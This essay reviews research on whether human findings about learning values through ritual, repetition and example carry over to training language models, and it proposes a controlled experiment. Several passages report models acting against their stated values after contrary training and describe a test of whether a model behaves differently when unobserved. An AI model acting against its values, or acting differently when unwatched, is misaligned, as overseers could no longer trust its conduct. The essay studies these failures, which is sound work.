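Children seemed to learn from a hypocritical adult to praise generosity without practising it, and abuse scandals led Americans to leave their churches without much changing their beliefs. Both findings suggest that bad examples harm people's conduct more than their professed beliefs, though neither shows how many bad examples it takes.

Baines and colleagues found the same split in models, which still professed the charter after contrary examples had changed their choices. This has a straightforward counterpart in training, because later examples adjust the same parameters as the earlier documents. But the training algorithm adjusts those parameters to fit each example, while people can explain a contrary example away. A Catholic, for instance, can blame a scandal on wicked priests and negligent bishops and still believe what they taught.

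Reminding a model of its values may not undo the effects of training that rewarded harmful answers. After Khursheed and colleagues had trained their models this way, they tried putting the constitution in the model's instructions and, separately, starting its reasoning with a reminder. Neither brought harmful answers back near their original level. Models may therefore not benefit from reminders the way Stein and colleagues suggest worshippers do.

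### New wording and new purposes

The evidence that varied repetition works better comes mainly from models. Few experiments on the illusory truth effect reworded the statements, and those few showed no clear advantage. Variety helped in some advertising experiments, but those measured attitudes to products. Several teams have found that training on varied text makes facts much easier for models to use.

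In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of variety helps. They used 36 documents that were new to the models, a mix of computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. One group of models trained repeatedly on the originals, a second cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases of each, and a third trained only on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material. All the groups trained on the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions correctly in a version of the experiment that closely imitated ordinary pretraining.

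| Training text | Facts stated in the originals | Inferences from those facts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Blogs, textbooks and questions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, although they helped in other runs that updated the model after smaller batches of text. Explaining the material for a different kind of reader helped considerably, even with facts that the originals stated outright. The new texts contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so more frequent exposure to the answers does not explain the gain. Larger models benefited more, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained little.

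A preacher who explains forgiveness to a quarrelling couple and then to a class of ten-year-olds varies the message more than someone who reads the same parable in two translations, which is closer to paraphrase. Developers have good reason to prefer the first kind of variety, but the evidence for it concerns facts rather than values, and research on human ritual adds very little.

### Reading a script and improvising

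In King and Janis's experiments, students changed their opinions more when they argued a case in their own words than when they read it aloud. Those experiments were small and are now old, although the 39-laboratory replication found a small change among students who had to think of their own arguments. It is hard to say whether training is more like speaking or listening.

In next-token training, a model has to predict every word, which is more active than overhearing someone else. But after each prediction, the software supplies the actual word from the text. If the text reads, "I told her about the crack because she would be the one on the ladder," the model might have predicted "and she thanked me" after "crack", but it then has to predict the next word as if it had written "because" itself. An actor could do something similar by covering his script with a card, guessing each word and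 then sliding the card along to reveal it. This takes more effort than reading aloud, but the actor is still following the playwright's argument rather than making his own.

Training a model on its own reasoned answers looks more like improvisation. Kutasov and colleagues' better examples were answers Claude had written under extra instructions, and Khursheed and colleagues' model learned from answers it had written while given a constitution. The parallel is fairly close, because King and Janis's improvisers also argued a side someone else had chosen.

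However, composing an answer teaches a model nothing by itself. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and a developer trains it on a large sample of its own unedited answers. Each "yes" pushes the score of "yes" up with a strength of 0.3, and each "no" pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. The average push is:

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The model learns something only if the developers change the answers, whether by adding instructions, selecting the good ones or rewriting them. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' results, because Claude also wrote the less effective examples, so the difference must have come from what the answers contained, not from who wrote them. Reinforcement learning is even closer to improvisation, because the model composes each answer itself. Yet when Baines and colleagues used it, the model trained on the charter still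 chose the cheapest crew more than half the time.

Evidence conflicts on whether models internalize values better from first-person text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave about a tenth of their pretraining documents short comments in which an assistant reflected on the text in light of its values. In small models, first-person comments made the finished assistant follow its constitution better, whereas third-person comments left it close to a model trained without comments. But the later chat training also used first-person reflections, and this match may explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues turned documents about Claude's values into conversations in which the assistant stated the same content itself. Models trained on the documents learned the facts better than models trained on the conversations, and answered open-ended questions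 at least as well. Nobody yet knows whether putting a value in its own words teaches a model anything that equally good text by another author would not.

### Boredom, choice, guilt and belonging

Too much repetition harms both worshippers and models, but that doesn't make overfitting a kind of boredom. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained repeatedly on invented documents soon reproduced passages word for word. Their loss on similar, unseen documents fell at first and then rose.

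Boredom in a parishioner and overfitting in a model are nearly opposite problems. A bored parishioner stops listening and takes in less of the sermon, whereas an overfitted model has learned the exact wording too well. The Kivung members who tired of their routine still believed what it taught but had lost the will to continue. A model doesn't make that choice, because the developer decides how many times it trains on each document. Fresh material helps with both problems, which may be why they look alike. A break from church might also restore a parishioner's interest, but pausing training would not change an overfitted model.

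Felt choice is also unlikely to carry over. The 39-laboratory replication weakened the case that it changes people's beliefs, and a training algorithm adjusts a model in the same way whether or not the model could have refused. Text that tells an assistant it is free to disagree may still affect how it talks, but only because the model learns from it as it does from any other text.

Guilt and belonging are harder to rule out, because whether models have such states is an open question, but the results on value text can be explained without them. A model can learn the sentence "I would be ashamed to lie" the same way it learns any other. Kelman's identification has a partial counterpart, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in a story was called Claude. A name can trigger behaviour that a model has learned to associate with it, without any loyalty to a group.

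The table summarizes the verdicts.

| Human finding | Human evidence | Counterpart in training | Model evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons help people extend rules to new cases | Suggestive but thin | Text links the rule to relevant features | Mostly positive, except under contrary rewards | Probably carries over |
| Shown conduct adds to stated values | Good for imitation, weaker for lasting values | Examples to imitate | Positive | Carries over, probably through another mechanism |
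| Contrary examples undo professed values | Moderate | Later examples adjust the same parameters | Strong | Carries over, though the amount needed may differ |
| Varied repetition beats verbatim repetition | Weak | More ways to reach the same content | Strong for facts | Well supported, but by models |
| Improvising persuades more than reading a script | Small, old experiments | Training on a model's own reasoned answers | No clean comparison | Open |
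| Boredom weakens motivation | Moderate | None; overfitting is a different problem | None | Probably does not carry over |
| Felt choice, guilt and belonging shape commitment | Mixed | None established | Other explanations are enough | Probably does not carry over |
| A costly act shows that the speaker is sincere | Moderate | None for the cost itself | Apparent credibility matters little | Probably does not carry over |

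### Raising a model like a child

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue from human development as a whole instead of from particular findings. They think values are easy to strip from today's models because developers add them after the models have acquired their abilities. They propose writing values into the training text from the beginning. A single narrator would present all of it as personal experience ("Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*"), talk with teachers and relatives, and progress from simple definitions of honesty to difficult dilemmas. In one example, a kind grandfather teaches care for the woods while explaining forestry. The researchers also point out that children can become decent people without being able to recite the rules they live by.

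Aydin and colleagues are wary of treating models as human, but argue that people are the only example we have of aligning an organism with general intelligence. That is a reason to look at childhood for ideas, though it doesn't show which parts of childhood matter. A real grandfather notices when a child is careless with an axe and responds, whereas a fictional one in a training corpus says the same words however the model behaves. Children also inherit dispositions from their parents, so even a successful upbringing is uncertain evidence for any particular way of teaching.

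Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with values built in from the start would be harder to adapt to other purposes, though they doubt that this is a loss. They would also use existing models to rewrite the training text, so the new model would learn its values from the kind of model they criticize. They argue that these existing models would behave well as long as nobody was trying to manipulate them. But the models could still pass on mistakes in their ordinary judgement, and these mistakes would be harder to remove if the method worked as intended.

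The closest test of the proposal so far is an experiment by Minder and colleagues, who include three of the proposal's five authors. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the assistant's comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only near the end. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the first chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. The difference was about 4 points in an earlier experiment with smaller models and less text. But late comments worked at least as well for teaching a model to resist users who try to trick it into harmful answers.

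The result supports spreading value text widely, but it is weaker evidence that models have a formative early period like childhood. The first model was trained on comments throughout pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from that of long exposure to the values in many contexts. Training a model on comments only in the first tenth of pretraining would help to separate them. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them only in the last tenth. The advantage in dilemmas also depended on later chat training in the same reflective style. Minder and colleagues did not test progressing from easy lessons to hard ones.

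The most interesting result for the study of ritual came from training the finished models on chemistry. All of them became less aligned, but mixing in one old safety conversation for every 20 chemistry examples largely prevented this. This small, regular repetition of familiar material among other work is the closest parallel in these experiments to a weekly religious service. It probably works by preventing forgetting. If so, this is a reason to repeat values during later training, even if repetition could not instil them in the first place.

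### An experiment to separate the candidates

Most experiments on value text change several things at once. Researchers could separate them by teaching a value that models are unlikely to have learned already. Imagine a library that lends tools, where an AI clerk must tell each borrower a tool's worst fault before saying anything else about it. Every model trains on 10 million tokens about this library, and the researchers vary three features of the text:

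- **Wording.** The text is either one 500-token document repeated 20,000 times or 20,000 different documents of the same length.
- **Reasons.** It either explains that the borrower is the one who will get hurt or spends the same number of words on the library's history.
- **Demonstrations.** It either shows the clerk dealing with a borrower or describes the practice in general terms.

Combining these features gives eight kinds of text. A ninth should contain no values. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a suitable example, a handbook on careful work that imitates the structure and tone of Claude's constitution but leaves out ethics. A similar handbook for the tool library would show how much of any improvement comes from earnest instructions of any kind.

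All the models then go through the same chat training, with examples in which borrowers ask about faults before anything else. A candid clerk and a merely obliging one would give the same answers, so the examples teach the clerk's job without showing whether the clerk is motivated by candor or a wish to oblige. The researchers can then apply the five tests of internalization.

1. **Unobserved.** Half of the test conversations mention that a manager will read them, and the other half do not.
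2. **New situations.** The model has to describe a used car, or a computer program that it has written itself.
3. **Cost.** The clerk earns a fee for each loan, and the researchers raise the fee step by step.
4. **Contrary pressure.** A borrower argues that talk of faults puts people off. In a separate run, 2% of the chat examples show the clerk hiding a fault.
5. **Ownership.** The researchers ask what the clerk values and what the model itself values. This test should count least, because training text can supply the answer.

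With five training runs for each kind of text, the experiment would need 45 runs. To measure the effect of reasons, the researchers would compare the 20 runs whose text gave reasons with the 20 whose text did not, and could reuse the same 40 runs to measure the effects of wording and demonstrations. If scores typically differ by 8 percentage points between runs on the same text, the standard error of each comparison is 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 2.5 points. The researchers could then reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, which is far smaller than many of the effects Baines and colleagues reported.

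Testing each feature separately would show what it contributes. If varied wording helped models describe the rule but not follow it when the fee was high, it would be improving their knowledge of the value more than their commitment to it. If reasons work by showing which features of a case matter, they should help most with the used car. If demonstrations helped only in conversations about tools, models would be copying the clerk's behaviour without applying the value behind it to other situations.

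A further experiment could test improvisation. Two models would each write 20,000 documents about the clerk under the same instructions. One copy of each model would then train on the documents that model wrote, and another copy would train on the other model's documents. Every document would be one model's own words and the other model's script, so the researchers could measure the effect of authorship even if one model wrote better documents.
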